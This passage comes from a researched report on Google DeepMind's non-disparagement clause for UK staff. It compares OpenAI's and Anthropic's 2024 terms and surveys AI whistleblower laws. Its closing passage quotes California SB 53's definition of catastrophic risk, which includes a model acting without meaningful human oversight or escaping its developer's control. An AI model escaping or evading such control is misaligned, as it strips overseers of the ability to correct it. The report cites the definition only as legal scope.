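On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article for the newsletter Hard Reset, that Google was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively because of Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn interviewed Liguori and two current employees but does not say who told her this. As of 5 December, there was no public report that Google had amended them.

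"Amend" could also mean several things. Google might delete the ban, limit it to a year or two, or add an exception for safety. Liguori told Steinhorn that "criticism is not disparagement", and Google could adopt that distinction by allowing honest criticism and forbidding malicious abuse. That would help, but a researcher would still have to guess whether a judge would consider her article criticism or abuse.

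### What the promise is worth

English courts will sometimes hold people to a promise that isn't part of any contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The best-known case is *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947). In 1940 the owner of a block of London flats agreed to halve the rent for the company that leased it, because the war had left many flats empty. By 1945 the flats were full, and the owner wanted the full rent again. The High Court allowed this from then on, but the judge said the owner could not have claimed the other half for the war years.

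Lawyers also use the term "waiver", which here means much the same thing. It would mean that Google led someone to believe it would not enforce a right, and a court then stopped it from doing so.

Suppose a researcher leaves Google in January 2027 and publishes a critical article in March. If Google sued, she could use its promise as a defence. She would have to show that the promise was clear, that she acted on it and that it would be unfair for Google to break it. If the executive plainly said that Google would not enforce the clause against people who had left, she should have a good case. The executive's rank would also help, because staff could reasonably assume that a senior manager discussing their contracts spoke for the company.

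Liguori's position is weaker. She had already spoken to the BBC when the promise became public, and Ette Media interviewed her days before the Post's report, so she can hardly say that she gave those interviews because of the promise. She could rely on it for her interview with Breese, which took place after the announcement. In theory, Google could sue over the earliest interviews until late 2032, when its six years to do so run out. That would be a very strange lawsuit, given what Google has since said, but the promise may not rule it out.

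People who left years ago would probably have to rely on press reports of what Google said, because the executive spoke to current UK staff. They could argue that when Google gave its statement to a newspaper, it expected them to read it and act on it. A court might agree, but their case would be stronger if Google had written to them.

Google could also withdraw its promise. In *Tool Metal Manufacturing v Tungsten Electric* (1955), a patent owner had stopped collecting certain payments during the war, and the House of Lords held that it could resume collecting them after giving reasonable notice. In *Ajayi v Briscoe* (1964), the Privy Council said that such a promise becomes final only if the person who relied on it can no longer return to their earlier position.

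Google probably could not claim damages for the researcher's March 2027 article, because she cannot unpublish what people have already read. But suppose Google, under new management, announces in 2029 that it will enforce old contracts from January 2030. If she publishes a second article after that, the old promise probably won't protect her. It is less clear whether she would have to take the first article off her website.

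Her contract may also say, as many do, that the parties can change it only in a signed document. The Supreme Court upheld such a term in *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018), in which a company that rented offices said its landlord had agreed by telephone to let it pay its arrears later. The court held that the call had not changed the contract. It left room for estoppel, but only on the basis of something more than the informal promise itself. If the DeepMind contracts have a similar term, Google could argue that a remark at a staff meeting changed nothing. An email would at least record the exact words, and might count as signed writing if the executive's name was at the bottom.

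The promise still has value, though it is not a complete defence. Judges have discretion over whether to grant an injunction, and they would surely ask why Google needed to silence this researcher when it had told her colleagues that it would silence nobody and no longer asks recruits to make the commitment she made. A lawyer could fairly tell her in December 2026 that her risk was lower than it had been in October.

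### How Google could remove the clause

Google and an employee can delete the clause by signing a variation of the contract, which neither side can then undo alone. English law normally requires each side to give something in return for the other's promise, and an employee who is freed from a restriction may give Google nothing. Courts don't ask whether the exchange is fair, though, so a £1 payment from the employee would be enough.

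A deed avoids this difficulty because it is a formal document that binds the person who makes it even if they get nothing in return. A company can make one by having two directors sign it, or one director in front of a witness, as long as the document is clearly meant to be a deed.

Google could release everyone who has ever signed the clause, including people it has lost touch with, by making a deed poll. Only one party makes a deed poll, so Google would not need the employees' signatures. It could publish the deed, and a former researcher could show it to her lawyer, her next employer or a newspaper.

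| | Informal promise | Signed variation | Deed of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the employee have to give something in return? | No | Yes, but £1 is enough | No |
| Must she have acted on it? | Yes | No | No |
| Can Google withdraw it alone? | Usually, with reasonable notice | No | No, unless the deed allows it |
| Does it cover people who have left? | Uncertain | Only if they sign | Yes, if it identifies them |
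| Does it cover past criticism? | Doubtful | Only if the wording includes it | Only if the wording includes it |

A variation that deletes the clause only from today might leave Google free to sue over last year's interview, so Liguori would need a release that also covered the past. The release should bind every company in the group, because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 sometimes lets a company enforce a term written for its benefit in a contract it did not sign. A release from the employing company alone might therefore leave the parent company, Alphabet, with a claim. The release should also cover any settlement in which a departing employee repeated the non-disparagement promise.

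None of this is difficult for a company with Google's lawyers. OpenAI released former employees in writing in 2024.

### People who still work at Google

The non-enforcement promise does not protect current employees, and it may be unclear when someone's employment ends. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* describes complaints about long notice periods at DeepMind, as well as non-competes. An engineer who resigns with six months' notice is still an employee until the notice runs out, even if Google sends her home on the first day. She would not yet have "left" if she criticised the company in the second month.

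As worded, Breese's promise has another gap, because it covers only people who criticise Google after leaving. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned in October, had posted in April that he felt ashamed to work there. Read literally, the promise would cover what he has said since he left but not the April post. Google may well not intend this distinction, which is a good reason for it to put its intentions in writing.

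Even if Google deleted the whole clause, current staff could not say whatever they liked. English law implies a duty of fidelity into every employment contract, so an employee must serve her employer loyally while she works there. She need not agree with every decision, but a public campaign against Google's products could breach the duty, and Google could discipline or dismiss her. If she claimed unfair dismissal, the tribunal would consider whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed her for what she said.

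In its public code of conduct, Google also tells staff not to disclose confidential information or give the impression that they speak for the company without authorisation. This applies to social media and the press, and separate communications policies give the details. These rules are fairly ordinary for a large company and leave an engineer some room to express personal opinions that reveal no secrets, but the non-disparagement clause removes much of that room.

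The case of the London engineer who handed out flyers may show how far the Equality Act 2010, which protects some philosophical beliefs, covers current staff. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, he also alleges discrimination over his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. If he wins on this ground, colleagues with similar convictions could have some protection even when whistleblowing law does not cover what they say. Google disputes his account. Tribunals also distinguish between holding a belief and expressing it unreasonably, so he could lose over the flyers even if his belief is protected.

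The duty of fidelity ends with the job. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that a former employee who has made no express promise must protect trade secrets and similarly confidential information, but not everything he had to keep quiet about while employed. That remaining duty doesn't stop a former engineer from publicly calling Google reckless. The non-disparagement clause is therefore the main restriction on honest criticism by people who have left, and removing it would help them far more than those who stay.

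### The internal channels

In its code of conduct, Google encourages staff to raise concerns with a manager, human resources or its ethics and compliance team, which also has a helpline, and forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations. The code ends by urging employees to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. Google DeepMind has described a Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that reviews the lab's projects against the company's AI principles.

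An employee has good legal reasons to use these channels, because whistleblowing law favours people who tell their employer first. A dated email stating the facts could be her most useful evidence. Google also needs to hear about a dangerous fault before anyone else, because it can fix the problem.

But the staff had asked for permission to warn the public, which a report to the compliance team doesn't do. The company also judges complaints about itself. This may work well enough for a mistake by one team, which senior managers have good reason to correct, but it is likely to work much worse if the complaint is about a contract those managers negotiated.

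The experience of the military critics supports this worry. In the spring Liguori told Bloomberg that management's answer to staff concerns was "all left very broad", IBTimes UK reports. She also told Ette Media that employees and an outside consultancy had warned Google about possible human rights violations before it signed the Nimbus contract. The advice, she said, was to withhold AI tools and write Google's AI principles into the contract. Turner took his proposals on military AI as far as the lab's chief executive, but nothing came of them.

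These accounts come from people who lost the argument, and a company can listen carefully to a proposal and still reject it. They also concern policy, where staff and executives may simply disagree. They are weak evidence of how Google would treat a report that a model had failed a safety test. The spokesperson's remarks don't show how many such reports staff make or what happens to them.

### The responsibility team's move

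Two months before the protest, Google moved a team that looks for dangers in its models out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the part of the company that runs lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter item, summarises a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo, who had seen the internal email announcing the move. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganisation to early September.

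The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Shopifreaks reports that staff told managers the move would make the team less independent and less able to see what the Gemini developers were building. DIGITIMES adds that people inside the company feared the move would make risks and cybersecurity threats in new models harder to identify. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, reports the same concerns about access and independence.

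Google had made the argument about access two years earlier, when it moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind in April 2024. It said in *Building for our AI future* that the move would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". If being close to the developers helped then, the staff can reasonably ask why it matters less now that the models are much more capable.

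The move is defensible. People who test a product should not answer to the people who want to release it, and a team outside DeepMind may find it easier to give the Gemini developers bad news. But global affairs has to defend Google to governments and the public, so it has its own reasons to dislike an alarming result. The testers would be more independent if they reported to the board or to a unit with no stake in the launch or the lobbying.

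The move makes the channels for complaints less reassuring, though it closes none of them and no reporting links it to the non-disparagement clause. A Gemini engineer worried about a biological weapons test would naturally want to talk to the specialists who run those tests, and they now work for the part of Google that manages its political relationships.

Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Jeff Dean, the target of Turner's petition, was also leaving, with several colleagues, to start a company. An executive who gives staff an assurance may be gone by the time they need it.

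### Is the matter settled?

Google has not set out a full defence of its position, but its statements suggest one. It has told staff that it won't use the clause against people who leave, and it has stopped putting the lifelong ban in new contracts. UK law already overrides the old wording when someone makes a protected disclosure. Liguori has criticised the company repeatedly in interviews, and no lawsuit has been reported. On this view, the staff are worrying about old contract wording that no longer has any practical effect, and anyone with a serious concern can raise it internally.

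This argument is stronger than most of the coverage suggests. The chance that Google will sue a former researcher over an honest article is probably now very small, and if it did, the researcher's lawyers would immediately tell the judge about the promise.

International Business Times reports that staff say executives' assurances still leave them unsure what they can say in public. Spider's Web also says that an employer's assurance does not remove a term from a signed contract. They are right about the law, because Google could withdraw the assurances with reasonable notice. Someone who leaves in 2027 and wants to criticise Google in 2040 would be relying on the word of an executive she may never have met, and even a small risk of a ruinous lawsuit can be enough to keep people quiet.

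If Google will never use the clause, as it says, it would also lose nothing by deleting it beyond the time spent on paperwork. Google might want to keep the clause for an extreme case, such as a former employee who runs a long and malicious campaign against it. But then the promise would have an exception that Google has not disclosed, and the staff would be right not to rely on it.

The administrative objection is weak, because a single deed poll could cover everyone. If Steinhorn is right that Google is considering amendments, Google may have reached a similar conclusion. Former employees have the most to gain, but Google could easily miss them if it only sends revised contracts to current employees.

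## How the case compares with OpenAI's in 2024

OpenAI also used to ban former employees from ever criticising it. It released most of them in May 2024, within a week of the ban becoming public. OpenAI's ban was harsher than Google's in most ways, though it was probably easier to challenge in court.

### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a share in the company. Employees earned it in stages and generally thought of the portion that had vested as already theirs. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, so one person's vested equity could be worth millions.

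People came across the ban on criticism when they left. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the American news site Vox, reported that the exit agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not even admit that the agreement existed. On 22 May, five days after Piper's article, Vox published company documents that showed how OpenAI got people to sign:

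1. An employee's equity came with the rules of the holding company that managed it. Under those rules, people who left would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days.
2. When she resigned, OpenAI sent her the release and a letter repeating the 60-day rule. A release normally just gives up the right to sue over past events, but this one also contained the lifelong ban on criticism and the secrecy term.
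3. She had to decide quickly. In two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days, although the rules allowed 60.
4. If she signed, she kept the equity she had already earned and got nothing else. If she refused, or later broke the agreement, OpenAI could cancel it.

California law generally requires that departing employees have at least five business days to consult a lawyer about an exit agreement, so seven days is about as short as it allows. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that refusing to sign could affect their equity and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

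Most people signed. When one former employee declined and found a lawyer, OpenAI instead threatened to bar him from future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are the occasional sales in which a private company lets people sell their shares. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so he would have owned shares he could not sell. Google could not easily make this threat, because anyone who owns Alphabet shares can sell them on the stock market.

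OpenAI's agreement also had a legal weakness, because it offered people only equity they had already earned in return for their promise. The company could have argued that the equity had always carried this condition, but an employee who read that she would have to sign a release had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism. Google's case is simpler because its recruits got a job in return for their promise.

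### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He told reporters that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to the NZ Herald.

Kokotajlo explained the decision on the forum LessWrong, after a user called simeon_c suggested that donors could repay some of what he had lost. He wrote that the equity would have made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but was not yet sure what he would say. Even after refusing, he was not completely free to speak, because he had agreed to confidentiality when he joined.

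OpenAI's threat was much stronger than Google's. If Kokotajlo had thought there was only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel his equity, refusing would still have cost him $170,000 on average. Publishing her article would cost the former DeepMind researcher in the earlier invented example £4,800 on average. Google would also have to sue her and win to take her money, whereas OpenAI could have cancelled Kokotajlo's equity itself and left him to sue to get it back.

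Others in the discussion thought donors would do better to fund a lawsuit against OpenAI, because a lawsuit might protect everyone who had left and would not reward the company. Some argued that anyone who had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement should not hold certain senior jobs in AI safety, because others might mistake their silence for approval. When such agreements are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee who never criticises the company is satisfied or has promised to keep quiet. Even her sincere praise becomes less convincing once people know about the ban on criticism, which also harms the company.

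### How OpenAI backed down

After Piper's article appeared on 17 May, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper this was a change of policy. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had included a provision for cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that he "did not know this was happening" and that he should have known.

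The documents Vox published made Altman's explanation harder to believe. He had signed the holding company's rules in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling people they had to sign a release to keep their equity. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman had known. His signature doesn't prove that he read every page, since chief executives sign many long documents. Kwon's letter is harder to explain because it stated the threat plainly.

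Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, promising not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee, and the two sides will often have negotiated it. The release covered a majority of former employees, according to Bloomberg, but the number who still had to keep quiet is not publicly known.

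OpenAI may not have fully released its former employees from the ban. CNBC, which also saw the message, described it as a promise not to enforce the ban, much like the one Google made in 2026. But OpenAI sent its promise to former employees in writing, while Google's former staff had to read about theirs in the press. In August 2024, Altman also wrote publicly that OpenAI had "voided" the terms. Anyone OpenAI later sued could have shown a judge both statements.

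OpenAI also still controlled who could sell shares. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote on 24 May that he had signed the agreement about a year earlier solely to keep his equity, and that OpenAI had just released him from it. He believed the company meant well, but thought many people would stay quiet until it gave them a legally enforceable promise of equal access to share sales. In June CNBC reported that OpenAI had agreed to treat current and former employees the same in those sales.

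Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity was a weak defence, because a company never has to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs and stays silent. Google's defence has the same problem, since the absence of lawsuits against former DeepMind staff may show either that Google is tolerant or that hardly anyone has tested the clause.

Some people did speak out after OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them contribute to Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company, arguing that OpenAI was betraying its charitable mission. Fortune reported that several of them, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, also signed an open letter on the subject. Kokotajlo could have done this without the release. Hilton's case is better evidence that the release mattered, because the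 agreement he signed would have forbidden him to criticise OpenAI.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's message, 13 current and former AI company employees published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven had left OpenAI and four still worked there. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed under their own names. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI researchers, endorsed it.

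The other two signatories came from Google DeepMind. Ramana Kumar had left the lab, while Neel Nanda, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was still there. Nanda wrote at the time that he had nothing to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought that any company trying to build such powerful technology had to earn the public's trust, and that protecting whistleblowers was an important first step. His signature shows that DeepMind staff could publicly support a right to warn without criticising Google, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if he had criticised the company.

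The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- **No bans on criticism.** Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with money they had already earned.
- **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, through a process whose anonymity they could verify.
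- **Open criticism.** Employees could also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- **No retaliation when other routes fail.** Companies would not punish people for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories agreed to use the anonymous channel first once a company had an adequate one, but wanted to keep the freedom to go public until then.

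OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline fell short of what the signatories wanted, because they had asked for a way to reach regulators and independent experts as well as the company. Google declined to comment to The New York Times.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was more sceptical of the letter and focused on how few details the signatories had given about what was wrong inside the company. The criticism was fair, because Kokotajlo's accusation that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence is an opinion that outsiders can't easily check. The signatories might have replied that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving the details. The London staff also gave reporters few details in 2026.

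Companies have made the most progress on ending bans on criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped their standard non-disparagement terms in 2024. Google stopped asking new recruits for a lifelong promise not to disparage it, but has not released the people who had already made one. The letter asked companies not to "enter into or enforce" such agreements, so Google's pledge not to enforce the clause against people who have left meets part of the request.

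The call for an anonymous channel has had less success. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to let staff report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company. The signatories wanted the same channel to reach an independent organisation as well, and no leading lab appears to have set up such a channel.

On open criticism, OpenAI published a policy in October 2024 explaining how staff could raise concerns. No leading lab appears to have promised not to punish someone who publishes confidential information as a last resort. This principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to trust an angry employee to judge whether the other routes had failed.

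### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made employees give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

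The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids impeding people from reporting possible breaches of securities law. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of an agreement even without evidence that the agreement silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no case in which KBR had enforced the statement to stop someone from reporting. The rule can also apply to private companies, as OpenAI was. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made people give up whistleblower rewards.

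The SEC investigates confidentially, and it does not appear to have penalized OpenAI by December 2026. Even a successful complaint would have had a narrow effect. The rule might protect an employee who told the SEC that OpenAI had misled investors about the safety of its products, but it would not protect her if she published an article calling the company reckless.

Unlike UK law, the SEC's rule still gives companies a financial reason to correct overbroad wording before anyone tests it. Section 43J makes a term void if it would block a protected disclosure, but it does not punish an employer for using the term. A company can therefore put an overbroad ban in many UK contracts at little legal risk.

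Alphabet's shares trade in the United States, so the rule might even matter to the London staff. If their contract discourages them from telling the SEC about a possible securities offence, someone could complain about the contract. But it might contain an exception for such reports, and it is unclear how far the SEC would pursue an employment agreement made in Britain.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

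In the summer of 2024, a user of the forum LessWrong alleged that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, had asked some people to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. But he acknowledged that it had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, which departing employees sign in return for a payment, and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

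McCandlish wrote that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so. Anthropic also promised not to enforce the old agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company. That October, Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that any future non-disparagement clause would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

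Anthropic's severance agreements were less coercive than OpenAI's exit agreement because people who refused to sign missed out only on extra money and kept what they had already earned. The secrecy was harder to defend, and McCandlish said Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been unclear about it.

Google's non-enforcement promise is broader than Anthropic's in one respect because, as reported, it covers any criticism by people who have left. It would therefore apply to Liguori's objections to military contracts, which Anthropic might not have counted as safety concerns. But Anthropic let people reveal that they had signed and made a lasting commitment about future agreements in its safety policy.

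### Is DeepMind's clause the most restrictive?

Liguori told Steinhorn that, according to her own research, no other frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) has such a restrictive non-disparagement clause. Steinhorn does not say which contracts Liguori compared, and most AI companies do not publish theirs.

If Liguori meant clauses that labs have ever used, she was wrong. OpenAI's ban also lasted for life, was secret and carried a far more immediate penalty. DeepMind was also not the only lab to put such a clause in employment contracts. Anthropic admitted using non-disparagement terms in some contracts outside the United States, though McCandlish did not say how long those terms lasted, so they may have been milder.

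Her claim is more plausible for late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both dropped their standard non-disparagement terms two years earlier, and there is no sign that either has brought them back. Google has dropped its lifelong ban on criticism for new recruits, so the comparison now depends on older contracts that are still in force. Of the three companies whose practices are best known, Google is the only one known to have left such a ban in many ordinary employment contracts.

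Meta is a harder case for Liguori's claim. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left the company in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a highly critical memoir. Meta went to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. Louise Haigh, a British MP, told the House of Commons that September that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 each time she broke the agreement.

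An agreement like Wynn-Williams's with Meta, which the company enforced eight years later with a fixed penalty for each breach, is arguably more restrictive for the people who sign it than one that Google promises to ignore. However, Meta's AI researchers may have signed nothing similar, and Wynn-Williams did not work on AI models. Her book also became a bestseller after Meta tried to restrict its promotion, which supports the argument that suing a critic brings the criticism more readers, although she still suffered badly for publishing it.

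Too little public information exists about xAI, the Chinese labs and other developers to rank their contracts. Liguori may well be right that DeepMind's clause is unusually broad for a term that ordinary researchers accept on joining, but confirming this would require seeing competitors' contracts.

### Where the comparison holds

The table compares OpenAI's exit agreement with the older UK contracts at DeepMind. Neither company's full governing-law terms are public, so those entries are inferences from where the employees worked.

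| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| When people signed | When they left, with as little as seven days to decide | When they joined |
| What they got in return | Equity they had already earned | A job and its pay |
| Penalty for breaking it | Loss of vested equity | A possible lawsuit for damages or an injunction |
| Duration | For life | No end date |
| Governing law | Probably Californian | Probably English |
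| How it became public | Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Vox obtained the documents | Liguori resigned and spoke out, and The Washington Post examined a contract |
| What the company withdrew | The threat to equity, and the ban itself except where it was mutual | The ban after employment, for new recruits only |

The main similarity is that both companies asked people to agree never to criticize them, even honestly, including criticism based on public facts. Neither needed the ban to protect its secrets, since staff at both were also bound by confidentiality. When the ban became public, both companies stressed that they had not used it.

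In both cases, one person's decision also made the ban public. Kokotajlo gave up the protection that signing offered, and Liguori risked a lawsuit. OpenAI's ban stayed hidden for about five years partly because a secrecy term kept people who had signed from warning their colleagues. No similar term has been reported in DeepMind's contracts, and Liguori's colleagues could find the clause by rereading documents they already had.

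The biggest difference is that OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. This made refusing to sign extremely expensive and gave OpenAI power over them without a court case. Nobody has reported that Google threatened anyone's shares, so suggesting that former DeepMind staff could lose their savings as soon as they criticise the company would exaggerate the case.

The timing of the agreements was worse for DeepMind's staff. An OpenAI employee knew when she signed what she had seen at the company and might want to criticise. Many DeepMind staff had to promise not to disparage the company in order to get the job, according to 24 Kanal's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account. Someone who joined before 2025 could have been relying on Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, with no reason to expect that she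 would later want to criticise the company for dropping it.

The difference in timing also affects how many people the clause covers. OpenAI's ban applied only to people who left and signed, so the company could have stopped that number from growing by changing its exit papers. Google's clause applies to everyone who accepted the old contract, including people who have not yet thought about leaving, and changing the terms for new recruits does not release them.

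OpenAI also moved much faster, writing to its former employees six days after Piper's first article. Google had not publicly amended its old contracts more than four weeks after The Washington Post's report. One likely reason is that OpenAI's threat worried almost everyone at the company, since anyone who held equity might leave one day and want to keep it. The revelation caused a "firestorm" among staff, according to Vox, in the same week that OpenAI lost two leaders of its safety research. A DeepMind engineer who doesn't want to criticise Google loses nothing obvious if the clause stays, so the staff who object to it have had to persuade colleagues with less at stake.

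## What a right to warn would have to contain

Deleting the non-disparagement clause would still leave DeepMind staff bound by confidentiality, so a full right to warn has two parts. The first is freedom to criticise the company, which it can grant by dropping the clause. The second is freedom to reveal confidential information about a serious danger, which needs rules because no company could let its staff publish anything that alarmed them.

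A right to warn would have to specify whom it protects, which dangers it covers, how sure they must be before speaking, who can receive the warning, how much they can reveal, and what happens to an employer that retaliates. Legislators in California, the EU and Washington have made different choices on these points, and none of their laws or bills would give an employee in London much protection.

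### Laws, bills and company policies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, but Google very probably has too, with its newest models. The law's whistleblower rules are part of California's labour code, which covers only employment contracts under Californian law, so they would not help someone whose contract is under English law.

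The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026, the date given in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. The Commission acknowledged that early users would lack legal protection, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

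Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the channel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A Gemini engineer in London could therefore probably send a report, anonymously if she liked. But if Google found out and sacked her, the Directive would not protect her, because it works through the national laws of EU countries and Britain left the EU before it had to pass one.

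Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with support from both parties. In June 2026, he and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). As of 5 December, there were no reports that Congress had passed either version. American courts presume that US laws apply only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and nothing in the bill does.

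Newer American proposals for regulating AI have mostly dropped protections for whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would have extended the leading state rules against retaliation nationwide (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, seems to have left these protections out, judging by the complaint in *Congress moves at tech pace*.

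By December Congress had three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* but do not discuss whistleblowers. They consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest. It would set binding safety standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both measures could help whistleblowers indirectly. The standards would let an employee report a broken rule instead of having to prove a danger, and the evaluators would give her a knowledgeable official nearby to tell.

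AI companies have also published their own policies. OpenAI's 2024 policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to approach government agencies. Anthropic promised in its safety policy that year to give staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it. xAI wrote in its 2025 risk framework that employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices, so their policies may help some staff there, but they don't bind Google.

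| | California's SB 53 | EU Directive and AI Act | US Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Proposed |
| Whom it protects | Employees, but only some of them for risks that break no law | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses, breaches of federal law and neglected dangers |
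| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Does it protect warnings to the public? | No | Yes, under conditions | No |
| Would it protect a London employee? | No | No, though she could probably use the AI Office's channel | Probably not |

### Whom to protect

A right to warn that covered only current staff would fail to address much of the problem at DeepMind. The Senate bill and the Directive expressly cover former workers. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious AI incidents. It is unclear whether that includes people who used to do that work.

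The definition is unclear even about which current employees count. LawAI notes that it could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer like Sofia Liguori, who worked on the electrical grid, would probably fall outside it even if she found evidence that a model was dangerous. In that case, California would still protect her if she reported that her company had broken the law, as it protects every employee, but not if she reported a danger that was legal.

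Limiting protection to specialists makes some sense, because they are more likely to be right about a technical risk. But people outside a safety team can see things its members cannot, such as a sales contract or a decision to bring forward a launch. Protecting only a small group also makes it easier for a company to guess who made an anonymous report.

California also removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to the California Legislature's own analysis. That was a bad choice, because AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The person who finds the problem may therefore have no protection when she reports it. The EU's rule is better on this point, since it covers contractors and even people who learned of a breach while applying for a job.

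### Which dangers count

California set a very high bar for dangers that break no law. In SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
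- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

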